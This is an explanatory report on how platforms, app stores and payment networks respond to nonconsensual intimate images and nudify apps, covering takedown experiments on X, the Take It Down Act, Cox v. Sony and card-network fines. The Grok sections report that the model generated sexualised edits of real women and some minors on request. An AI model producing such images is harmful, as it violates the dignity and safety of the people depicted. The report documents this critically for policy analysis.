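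X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that posted them. It removed none of the 25 in the nudity group during the three weeks of observation, and it did not penalize or warn the accounts that posted them. X's written policy called for immediately and permanently suspending anyone who originally posts such material.

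X received a specific complaint in every case, so unreported posts can't explain the difference. The pictures, X's owner and its revenue from the posts were also the same. That revenue was presumably close to zero, because each post had about eight views. X's legal exposure was very different, because Section 230 protected it from most claims by the woman in the picture but not from copyright claims. The copyright risk was also concrete at the time. Music publishers had sued X in June 2023 for more than $250 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Elon Musk’s X moves to dismiss music publishers’ $250m copyright lawsuit*. In March 2024, the judge let part of the case continue and wrote that "egregious delays in responding to valid takedown notices" could support liability, as *Twitter Music Lawsuit* (2024) reported.

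The two reporting procedures in the experiment differ in more than the penalty, though. A copyright complaint requires a name, an address and a formal legal statement, which may make it look more credible. When the researchers tried a brief copyright message in a pilot test, X asked for more information and did not remove the picture. X also allows consensual adult nudity, so its staff have to decide whether the woman agreed. Because the posts carried ordinary pornography hashtags, a cautious moderator might have hesitated over the nudity reports. But X accepted copyright claims from people who did not exist, so it can't have checked those very carefully.

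X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of a given woman within minutes of one another, which suggests that the sample contains about five separate decisions rather than 25. Even with five decisions in each group, a split this complete would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The more serious limits are that the experiment covered one company in one year and used new accounts with few followers. A real victim with a lawyer or a journalist helping her might have had more success.

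X also does not remove everything that copyright owners report. The publishers' trade association claimed to have sent X more than 300,000 notices, many of which did not lead to immediate removal, according to TorrentFreak's *X Asks Court to Dismiss Music Piracy Lawsuit* (2026). But X said in its own suit that the association sends thousands of requests a week and has forced it to suspend more than 50,000 users, according to Bloomberg Government's *X's Antitrust Suit Targets Common Music-Industry Copyright Moves*.

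Copyright complaints are a poor option for most victims of intimate deepfakes. Copyright in a photograph belongs to whoever took it, so a woman can file a complaint only over pictures she took herself. X also passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the picture.

Li concluded in an interview for Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The evidence for this is strong for X in 2024 but weaker for other platforms, some of which may have acted on nudity reports without any legal threat.

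### The Take It Down Act

Congress has since given nudity reports some legal force. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove reported nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours, along with any identical copies they know of. The duty applies to websites, apps and services that offer a forum for users' content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), and each violation can cost $53,088. The Act also makes it a crime for individuals to publish such images.

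The financial risk this adds for a platform depends on how often it expects to pay. If the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) penalised one ignored request in 1,000, each ignored request would cost the platform about $53 on average. At one in 10,000, the average would be about $5, roughly the amount at which the intermediary in the previous section's example starts to act. Unlike a chargeback, a penalty under the Act requires the FTC to choose a case and pursue it.

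The earliest check on compliance covered only reporting forms. Indicator examined 16 platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found a way to report intimate deepfakes on all but Apple's App Store, which may fall outside the duty. X's app had a new option that named the Act. Bluesky appeared to require an account to file a report. According to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026), the FTC expects platforms to accept requests from people who don't use the service.

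A form is easy to provide, and X had one in 2024 when it removed nothing, so outsiders need removal times to know whether the Act works. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to include figures on removal requests in their transparency reports. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the X experiment since the deadline.

So far the FTC has mostly issued warnings. Before the deadline, its chairman wrote to more than a dozen technology companies to remind them of their duties. The agency also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore their requests (FTC, 2026). Later in May it warned 12 nudify websites to comply or face legal action (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). In the FTC's template for those letters, staff say they have "reason to believe" that the site is a covered platform and has failed to comply. By early December,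 the agency had apparently not sued any platform under the Act.

Prosecutors have been quicker to pursue the people who make and publish the images, as in two 2026 actions that cost mainstream platforms nothing. In June, the Justice Department seized websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September, a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported this as the first sentence under the Take It Down Act.

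Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that enforcement would probably be politically uneven and that platforms close to the administration, particularly X, would face few consequences. If X's managers agree, they have less to fear from the Act than a rival with the same legal duties. Pfefferkorn also fears that platforms will remove too much. A platform risks a large fine if it leaves an image up, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. A malicious complaint could therefore lead a platform to remove consensual material published by sex workers, much as the Dutch hosts deleted a text that anyone was free to publish.

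The Act also leaves the victim to find the images herself. As Li pointed out to Hindi, she has to search for them, document them, file each request and start again when they reappear on another site. A bank in the same position can hire a firm that does this all day and knows whom to call at each host. The victim may want the material removed far more than any bank does, but the persistence Moore and Clayton found so effective takes money and time.

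### Cox v. Sony and the copyright threat

The legal threat that probably led X to act in 2024 has since weakened. Record companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were repeatedly downloading pirated music, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the finding of liability.

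Lower courts used to be able to hold a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew of a user's infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court now requires intent, and knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough to prove it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company encouraged the infringement or that its service is tailored to infringement.

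The notice-and-takedown rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protect hosts that remove infringing files, but this protection matters only if the hosts might otherwise have to pay damages. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to the breadth of the ruling. She argued that it leaves internet providers with no realistic prospect of liability for their users' infringement, and so with little reason to keep following the Act's rules. The majority replied that the protections are only a defence and create no liability of their own.

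Within two days of the Supreme Court's decision, X told the court in the music publishers' case that the justices had rejected the legal view on which the remaining claim depended (X Corp., *Notice of Supreme Court Decision and Request for a Status Conference*, 2026). In July, the two sides agreed to dismiss the case permanently (Mealey's, *X, Music Publishers Dismiss Induced Infringement Claims In Wake Of Cox*, 2026).

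However, X can still be sued for ignoring notices. On 31 March, a federal court in California let a photographer's suit against it go ahead. He said he had sent more than 100 notices about specific pictures and the company had done nothing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that the judge distinguished X from Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement. The ruling only allows the case to continue, and a higher court may disagree, but it concerns the kind of complaint that Li and colleagues filed, a request about a single picture at a single address.

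A company can also still be vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. Cox avoided this liability because its customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they downloaded. A marketplace that takes a commission on each pirated item would find that argument harder to make. Under this rule, the income that gives an intermediary a reason to tolerate misuse could also help make it liable.

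The ruling therefore removes most of the legal exposure of companies that only provide internet access, and reduces that of companies that store files by an uncertain amount. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, lawyers at Perkins Coie say they expect most providers to keep following the takedown rules as an extra layer of protection. The procedures already exist, and a company would save little by dismantling them while the courts are still working out what the decision means.

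*Cox* reduced what X stands to lose by ignoring copyright reports, and eight weeks later the Take It Down deadline increased what it stands to lose by ignoring nudity reports. If the risk of losing money drives removal, a repeat of the experiment should now find X acting on nudity reports within about 48 hours and, if anything, acting on copyright reports more slowly than before. If X still removed every picture in the copyright group and none in the nudity group, habit or the design of the reporting forms would be a better explanation than the law, unless X's managers don't expect the FTC to fine them.

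## Why do app stores remove nudify apps mostly after outsiders report them?

An app store takes a share of whatever a nudify app sells, while a free web host earns almost nothing from a phishing page. The app store case can therefore be used to test whether an intermediary polices less when it profits from the misuse and loses little by it, a part of the hypothesis that can't be tested with phishing sites.

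In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project typed words such as "nudify" and "undress" into the search boxes of Apple's and Google's app stores. It tested dozens of the top results, plus dozens of apps from a list CNBC provided. The tests used only free features and AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. The testers asked image and video generators to undress the woman in the picture, and tried to use face-swap apps to put a clothed woman's face on a naked body.

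They found 64 apps that could undress women, with 55 on Google Play, 47 in Apple's store, and 38 in both. The count included apps that would only put a woman in a bikini or similar clothing. AppMagic, an app analytics firm, estimated that the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue over their lifetimes. Those totals include people who used the apps for other things. DreamFace, for example, which Apple's store rated suitable for nine-year-olds, offers talking avatars and lip-sync videos, but it also turned a photo of a woman in a café into a video of her dancing topless.

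In the April study, the Tech Transparency Project looked at how the stores lead people to these apps. It set up new accounts, entered seven search terms and tested the first ten results for each, including advertisements. Of the apps that came up, 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 on Google Play could digitally undress women. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for such an app. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, including one with a template called "AI remove clothes".

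The stores' search suggestions led the researchers to more nudify apps, nine through Apple's suggestions and two through Google's. When they typed "AI NS", for example, Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw", and the results included several nudify apps. Across the investigation, 31 apps were rated suitable for minors. Google replied that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings on Google Play.

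A third study, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), used accounts for a fictitious 13-year-old boy, half of them with parental controls. The accounts could reach 135 apps. By then both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but the researchers also searched for broader terms such as "AI photo editor". The higher count doesn't mean that policing had got worse, because the researchers used twice as many search terms as in April and tested 15 results for each. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that the count also included apps that could only add bikinis or lingerie.

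| 2026 | Who complained | Apps identified | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project and CNBC | 47 on Apple, 55 on Google | Apple removed 27 or 28 and warned other developers; Google removed 31 |
| April | Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg News | 18 on Apple and 20 on Google in the main searches | Apple removed 15; Google removed 7 |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | 8 on Apple, 5 on Google | Google removed all 5; Apple said it had removed many such apps |
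| October | Tech Transparency Project | 135 across both stores | Apple rewrote its rules; Google suspended apps and restricted search terms |

### What outsiders can and cannot see

These removals followed complaints, but outsiders see only the apps that get through review. If Apple rejected 1,000 nudify apps and missed 47, researchers would find the 47. Apple told reporters in July that it had "proactively rejected many of these apps" and removed others, some after users flagged them, according to Digital Trends' *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*. Google said it had suspended hundreds. Neither company's statement gives the number it found by itself. U.S. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Apple for that number, and for the number of staff who look for such apps, in his *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps*, sent on 1 April 2026.

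Even so, neither store seems to have been looking very hard. The researchers found the apps by typing "nudify" into a search box. Apple and Google were also selling advertisements to some of the developers, which gave the companies a second chance to check them. The January report named Collart, an app that had generated a video of a woman taking off her dress. Google was still running advertisements for it when the researchers returned. By then Collart refused to produce nudity but would still put the woman in a bikini, and two other apps from the report had changed in the same way. Complaints therefore had some effect even on apps that stayed in the store.

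Google's spokesman said in April that the company investigates "when violations of our policies are reported to us". The model in the second section predicts this behavior from an intermediary that loses nothing from unreported material. But it also predicts that a store with very low exposure and a commission to lose would ignore the reports, and Apple and Google did not. Either they would lose more from bad publicity than from giving up the commission, or their managers object to the apps once someone brings them to their attention.

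### Is the commission large enough to matter?

The stores would have kept about $18 million of the $117 million in lifetime revenue at a 15% commission, or about $35 million at 30%. They may also have earned money from advertisements, which these figures leave out.

The analytics firm Appfigures estimated Apple's commissions in the United States at about $10 billion in 2024, and Google Play's revenue was $11.2 billion in 2019, according to court papers in a lawsuit against Google. Even the $35 million, spread over several years and two companies, is less than 0.2% of those two annual figures combined. It seems unlikely that anyone senior at Apple or Google set out to protect that money.

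The October apps had far higher sales, at $3.9 billion, which would mean a commission of $585 million to $1.2 billion. The $3.9 billion is what customers spent in the apps, although *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) gives it as Apple's and Google's own revenue. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, so they must include some very popular general-purpose editors, and most of their customers were presumably not using them to undress anyone. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the money came from misuse.

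A small total commission doesn't rule out the revenue explanation, because the model compares a store's gain and loss on each sale, however rich the company is. But when a store expects to lose almost nothing if a stranger gets hurt, it already has little incentive to remove the apps, and the commission reduces that incentive only slightly. The low expected loss must therefore be most of the explanation.

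Reviewing apps costs too little to excuse a store for missing the obvious ones. Suppose a store has 5,000 apps that edit or generate pictures of people, and a tester paid $50 an hour spends half an hour on each. One round of tests would cost $125,000, and monthly rounds $1.5 million a year. The number of apps is a guess, but the total would have to be a hundred times too low before the cost mattered to Apple.

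Nudify features are harder to catch when developers hide them. U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) describes how some developers add these features after their app has passed review, so a single test before listing won't catch them. Other developers keep them behind a paywall. According to Sherman, a *Wired* investigation published in early November found a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make deepfakes.

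Many of the apps are also dual-use. Eric Zeng of Georgetown, one of the researchers who tested 155 face-swap apps, told Indicator that nobody had designed the underlying models to avoid nudity and that neither developers nor stores were taking the necessary precautions. A store that removed every such app would lose a lot of legitimate business, which is the cost of false alarms in the model. It could instead require each developer to block nudity, and the changes to Collart suggest this is feasible.

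Removing an app can also expose a store to a lawsuit. Ex-Human, the developer of Botify AI and Photify AI, sued Apple for removing its apps and allegedly withholding $500,000, according to AppleInsider's *AI startup suing Apple over alleged arbitrary enforcement of App Store rules*. Critics had accused the company of letting users have sexualised chats with underage characters and digitally undress real people. Both apps stayed on Google Play, which faces roughly the same law as Apple's store and charges similar commissions, so legal risk and revenue can't easily explain why only Apple removed them.

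### What the stores police when the loss is theirs

When someone pays for an app with a stolen card and the cardholder disputes the charge, the loss first falls on the store because it is the merchant. In its fraud report for 2024, Apple said it had blocked more than $2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions and stopped people from using 4.7 million stolen cards. It also rejected more than 1.9 million app submissions over security, reliability, privacy or fraud. Google reported that in 2024 it kept 2.36 million rule-breaking apps off Google Play and banned 158,000 developer accounts. Much of Google's effort goes into stopping malware, which harms Android phone owners.

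The figures are the companies' own, and not every blocked transaction would have caused a loss. Still, both companies appear to run large, permanent operations that search for trouble before anyone complains, and neither has published anything comparable for nudify apps. These operations protect the companies and their customers, and the woman in the photograph may not be a customer.

Besides the difference in exposure, payment fraud is far more common, and chargebacks give the store millions of examples on which to train its systems. Apple receives no similar record of the images nudify apps produce. The comparison is therefore consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

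Apple's response to attempts to avoid its commission is a closer parallel, because it also involves a feature switched on after review. On 13 August 2020, Epic Games activated a payment system in the game *Fortnite* that let players pay Epic directly. Apple and Google both removed the game within hours. An Apple executive later testified that *Fortnite* had brought Apple more than $100 million in commission, about three times the highest estimate for all 64 nudify apps. Apple gave up that income because other developers would have copied Epic, putting its commission on every game at risk.

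Detection was easy in that case, since Epic announced what it had done. Nobody had to search for the next example either.

### Grok, January 2026

In December 2025, xAI let Grok edit images on X. Users soon found that they could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to put her in a bikini or underwear, and get the result as a public post. Some of the pictures showed minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images within weeks.

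*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains what was new about making these images with Grok on X. An abuser used to need a nudify tool, a photograph, a private place to generate the image and a separate site to share it on, but on X all of this took one post. The same company owned the model and the site where the images circulated, so the app stores were among the few outside companies that could put pressure on it.

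Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok until Elon Musk dealt with the problem. Their argument in Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* was partly about money. Apple and Google defend their control over app distribution by claiming, in public and in court, that their stores are safer than direct downloads. The senators wrote that ignoring Grok would undermine that claim. They also contrasted this inaction with the companies' quick removal of apps for reporting immigration enforcement, which followed pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

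Apple said nothing in public, but it told the senators in a letter dated 30 January, which NBC News later obtained, that it had already acted. Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. It found that both apps broke its rules and demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected the first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After the developers sent new versions, Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It warned that it could remove Grok, then approved the app after more changes.

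X and Grok stayed in the store throughout. In 2020 Apple had also offered to take *Fortnite* back once Epic complied, but it kept the game out of the store in the meantime. Apple also gave some smaller developers a warning in January, so its leniency was not unique to Musk. But removing X or Grok would have caused Apple unusual trouble. Many iPhone owners use X, Musk was close to the administration, and X and xAI had been suing Apple since August 2025 over claims that it favoured OpenAI's ChatGPT in the App Store. A removal would have given the two companies another complaint to take to court.

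It is hard to tell how much Apple's threat achieved. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* credits Apple with prompting xAI's changes, but the letter is Apple's own account to senators who had criticised the company. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations the same month. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop on 16 January (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026), and victims filed a class action a week later. Any of these could have led xAI to make the changes without Apple's threat.

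Grok still generated sexual images of real people after Apple had approved both apps, though the problem had shrunk. Between 19 February and 27 March, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok on X, sampled at random times of day. In 50,041 of them, Grok had generated an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as possible sexual images of real people. A person checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users seemed to be editing pictures of themselves. The researchers can't be sure that the person in each picture had refused consent.

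The study's definition covers more than nudity. The most common requests were for more revealing clothes, and 42% of the cases involved removing clothes or exposing more skin. The study has no matching sample from early January, so it can't measure the effect of Apple's intervention. But it shows that a version of X that satisfied Apple's reviewers was still producing these images every day.

The pattern of use suggests that X and Apple left easy measures untried. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 users who made repeated requests accounted for more than half. X could have found many of them by checking who kept asking for such pictures, and Apple could have required that check as a condition of approval.

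### Can a store be liable for taking the payment?

Section 230 protects a store that lists someone else's app, but it may not protect the store when it collects payments for the app. This question arose in lawsuits against Apple, Google and Meta over casino-style games, in which players buy virtual chips with real money and can never cash them out. The plaintiffs, some of whom lost large sums, say that the games are illegal gambling under state law and that the companies took a commission of about 30% on every purchase.

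In September 2022, Judge Edward Davila of the federal court in San Jose held that Section 230 barred claims against the companies for hosting and promoting the games, but not for processing the payments. In September 2025, he again refused to dismiss the payment claims and allowed the companies to appeal at once. He reasoned that a duty not to process payments for illegal gambling has nothing to do with publishing someone else's content.

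Under this reasoning, Apple would be immune for displaying the nudify app in the first section, but not necessarily for charging the customer $9.99 for a subscription and keeping $3.00. The commission would add to the store's legal exposure, as it does under vicarious liability in copyright. But one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the casino plaintiffs have an easier case because they paid the store themselves and want their money back. The woman in the photograph paid nothing, so she needs a law that makes it unlawful to help sell the service that made the fake nude image of her.

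In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, wrote to Apple and Google about 13 nudify apps and gave them 28 days to remove the apps and stop doing business with their developers. According to TechSpot, Chiu accuses the stores of "aiding and abetting" unlawful sales of deepfake pornography, because they host the apps, handle the payments and keep a share. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) describes the case as being about payment systems rather than content moderation.

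Other pressure has grown since the April report. In May, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition urging state attorneys general to take legal action against both stores. In October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked for comment on its third report, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against hidden features. Sherman, who campaigns for one of the coalition's groups, objects that Apple's existing rules already prohibited these apps. In November, Wyden, Markey and Luján asked both companies how they identify repeat offenders and monitor apps after approval.

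By early December, no state appeared to have sued either store over nudify apps. The lawsuits have instead targeted the owner of the Grok model. A law firm's class action against xAI on behalf of minors includes claims about images made through other companies' apps that license Grok, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026). In late November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over Grok's sexualised images.

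## Why do payment companies cut off some AI sites and keep others?

When a nudify app sells through Apple, Apple is the merchant, so the bank that handles Apple's payments can see little about the app. A website that sells directly needs its own acquirer (the bank that handles a merchant's card payments) or a payment firm that an acquirer sponsors. The card networks fine acquirers for their merchants' misconduct, so the acquirer can lose money over what the site sells even if every customer is happy. Few other intermediaries have contracts that make them pay when third parties are harmed.

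### How the networks fine banks for what merchants sell

Mastercard's general rulebook (2025) makes each acquirer responsible for its merchants. Rule 5.12.7 forbids any sale that is illegal or that, in Mastercard's sole discretion, may damage its reputation. One example is "images of nonconsensual sexual behavior". The rule doesn't mention AI, and a lawyer could argue that a faked nude picture doesn't show any "behavior", but Mastercard makes the final decision.

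Mastercard enforces the rule through its Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation (BRAM) programme. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) sets out the steps. A case can begin with Mastercard's own checks or with a tip from the police, a copyright owner, an industry group or a cardholder. Mastercard notifies the acquirer, which usually has five business days to send the merchant's contract and sales figures and a plan to stop the violation. In police cases, the acquirer has two days to report what it found.

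The acquirer then faces a fine of $200,000 for each offending merchant. If the acquirer can prove that the sales began less than 80 days before the notice, Mastercard can charge $2,500 a day instead. Mastercard may also reduce the fine, depending on who found the problem, how quickly the sales stopped, and whether the acquirer had hired an approved firm to monitor its merchants.

| What happened | Fine with approved monitoring | Fine without it |
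|---|---|---|
| The acquirer found and stopped the sales before Mastercard noticed | $0 | $0 |
| Mastercard found the sales, and they stopped within two business days | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Mastercard found the sales, and they continued for longer | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Under Mastercard's BRAM program, an acquirer pays nothing if it is the first to find a violation. If it paid for monitoring that missed the violation, it still saves $100,000 by acting quickly. The monitoring firm has to check all of a merchant's web addresses, including any members-only areas. These discounts reward acquirers for searching, whereas economists feared that Europe's e-Commerce Directive discouraged searching.

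Visa's equivalent is the Visa Integrity Risk Program, which replaced an older scheme in 2023. Its fines are harder to establish. In an advance copy of its Brazilian rules, Visa (2023) set a fine of $50,000 per merchant or web address from April 2024. The fine rises by $50,000 with each further violation, to a maximum of $150,000. It can reach $400,000 if the police identify child sexual abuse material. The Green Sheet (2023), an American trade magazine for payment firms, gives the same maximum, so the American amounts are probably similar, though Visa may have changed them since.

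Visa also makes some kinds of business expensive to serve. In its guide for acquirers, Visa (2023) sorts risky but legal businesses into three tiers, with online pornography, gambling, dating services and pharmacies at the top. An acquirer needs separate approval for each top-tier category and must examine each merchant's controls before accepting the merchant. The fees are known only from the trade press. According to The Green Sheet, an acquirer pays $100,000 to register for either of the top two tiers and $100,000 a year to stay registered, plus $950 a year for each merchant.

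AI image generators aren't in any of that guide's tiers, so an acquirer could sign one up as an ordinary software business and pay no special fee. If the site's users then start making pornography with it, the acquirer has to register for adult content, drop the site, or keep it without registering and risk Visa finding out. For an acquirer with no other adult business, the registration fee alone would probably exceed what it earns from a small site.

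Acquirers pass the risk on to merchants by contract. Visa requires every merchant agreement to forbid sales that the merchant should have known were illegal, and to let Visa limit or end the agreement. Nuvei's *Visa Integrity Risk Program*, a payment processor's guide for its merchants, also covers a related Mastercard programme, in which fines increase until the merchant complies. But a site with $40,000 in the bank is, like the vanished pan shop, judgment-proof for most of a $200,000 fine, and the acquirer pays the shortfall unless it has held back enough of the site's earnings.

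The acquirer pays the fine, Mastercard pays nothing, and the victim receives none of the money. An acquirer's exposure therefore depends on whether the network chooses to open a case, and the acquirer may also act on a guess about what the network will do. In July 2025, the game store Steam removed some adult games under pressure from payment firms. Mastercard responded that it had not required the restrictions and allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that the payment firms had cited Rule 5.12.7. Both statements can be true, because a processor that fears a fine has no reason to wait for Mastercard's instructions.

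### Civitai and Tensor.Art

Civitai is a site where people share AI image models, many of them trained by users to imitate a specific real person. In 2023 it took payments through Stripe, a large payment processor. At Stripe's standard rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the fee on Civitai's $5 monthly membership would be about 45 cents. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* contrasted Stripe's processing of Civitai's payments with its ban on adult content. Nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses surveyed by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, said Stripe had banned them. Stripe did not answer 404 Media's questions.

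Stripe probably served Civitai and refused performers because Civitai's connection to pornography was harder to detect. A performer's business is obvious from her website, while Civitai looked like a software company and its users made the pornography. A difference in revenue can't explain Stripe's decisions, since it charges both a fee.

Civitai moved to a new payment firm, Paddle, in August 2024 (Civitai, *Paddle*, 2024). In early May 2025, it banned some types of adult content and restricted images of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that it did so at the request of an unnamed payment provider, which still cut Civitai off. On 20 May, Civitai told its users that card payments would end on the 23rd, but the provider stopped them a day early without warning.

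Two days after that announcement, Civitai banned every model and image of a real person, however innocent. The ban even covered drawings of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The company planned to accept cryptocurrency and American bank transfers in the meantime, and said it had enough money to run for months.

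Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) gives the company's explanation for losing its provider: "Some payment companies label generative-AI platforms high risk", especially those that allow users' adult content. Civitai added that its processors had decided it was "still outside their comfort zone". This account comes from the merchant, which had an obvious interest in telling its users that they were not to blame. Neither notice mentions payment companies fearing lawsuits, but the second cites the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. The payment provider made its first demands after Congress had passed the Take It Down Act but before Trump signed it.

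Later events suggest that the payment companies objected to pornography in general at least as much as to images of real people. In October 2025, Civitai relaunched a separate site, Civitai Green, which took cards and allowed only safe-for-work material (Civitai, 2025). The main site, which the company called "freedom-first", seemingly still could not take cards, even though its ban on real people had removed the models most useful for harassing real women.

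Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted such models in July 2025. *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (404 Media, 2025) reports that the site announced it was "temporarily" restricting both pornography and images of real celebrities, citing "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations". Tensor.Art also disabled the feature that let users import their models from Civitai, and blamed the controversy around Civitai for its own trouble. This too is a merchant's account, and it leaves unclear whether a card network or a nervous processor set the requirements.

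Kraakman's test for a gatekeeper is whether its refusal stops wrongdoers or just sends them elsewhere. Payment pressure stopped two of the largest sites from offering models of real people, which nothing else had achieved. But Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and its users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of them on another model-sharing site. The people who copied them were giving them away, so there were no payments for a payment company to block.

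### Grok's subscriptions

Eight months after Civitai lost card payments, the payment companies faced a much larger merchant. On 9 January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Users who asked Grok for a picture received a reply that they could "subscribe to unlock these features" (IBTimes UK, *X Accused Of 'Monetising Sexual Harassment' By Charging Users*, 2026). Critics called the decision "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, 2026).

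Users did not really need to pay. Grok's separate app still made images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), and the Ars Technica article *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* described another way around the restriction. Still, for five days X advertised a subscription as the way to get the feature that people were abusing. On 14 January, xAI said it had blocked edits that put real people in bikinis or similar clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) noted that the block also applied to subscribers.

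The subscriptions stayed on sale throughout, and no card network or processor seems to have withdrawn its service. The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it* contrasted this with the industry's long record of aggressive action against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Center for Countering Digital Hate had found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 Grok-generated images from the 11 days to 8 January.

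Visa and Mastercard may have written privately to X's acquirer, as Apple wrote to X and xAI. BRAM cases are confidential, and an acquirer that ended the violation within two business days could have kept the merchant and much of its money. But Grok kept making the images for five days after the paywall appeared, so any private warning was slow to take effect. Civitai, by contrast, had already changed its rules when its payment provider left.

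### Why X and Civitai fared differently

The card networks set fines per merchant, so a fine is smaller relative to sales when the merchant is larger. Suppose an acquirer keeps 0.5% of a merchant's card sales after costs, an invented but plausible figure. It earns $10,000 a year from a site with $2 million in annual sales, so a $200,000 fine would wipe out 20 years of that income. If it thinks the chance of a fine is above 5% a year, it should drop the site. A merchant with $1 billion in annual sales earns it $5 million a year, so the same fine would wipe out about two weeks' income. It would keep that merchant even if it expected a fine every year, unless Mastercard threatened something worse.

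Mastercard can consider a merchant's sales when it reduces a fine, which may soften this effect for small sites. After repeated violations, it can also audit an acquirer at the acquirer's expense, and Visa can revoke an acquirer's right to sign up merchants. These penalties would be serious even for a bank with a billion-dollar client, but the network may be reluctant to use them because it also earns fees on the large merchant's sales.

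A large merchant brings in more money for payment companies, but a scandal there also attracts more reporters, so size doesn't guarantee protection. Visa and Mastercard both stopped payments to Pornhub, one of the most visited websites in the world, in December 2020, days after *The New York Times* described videos of abused children on the site. Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* credits the cutoff with making Pornhub remove millions of videos within days.

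The share of a merchant's sales that comes from abuse could also matter. An X subscription includes much besides image editing, and most subscribers presumably never used it to undress anyone. Dropping X would therefore mean refusing many honest customers, which is the cost *f* in the second section's formula. Civitai also had many innocent users, but a larger part of its business involved sexual images. No published figures compare the two. However, the networks' rules don't allow any share of a merchant's sales to be illegal, and Pornhub was cut off even though most of its videos were legal.

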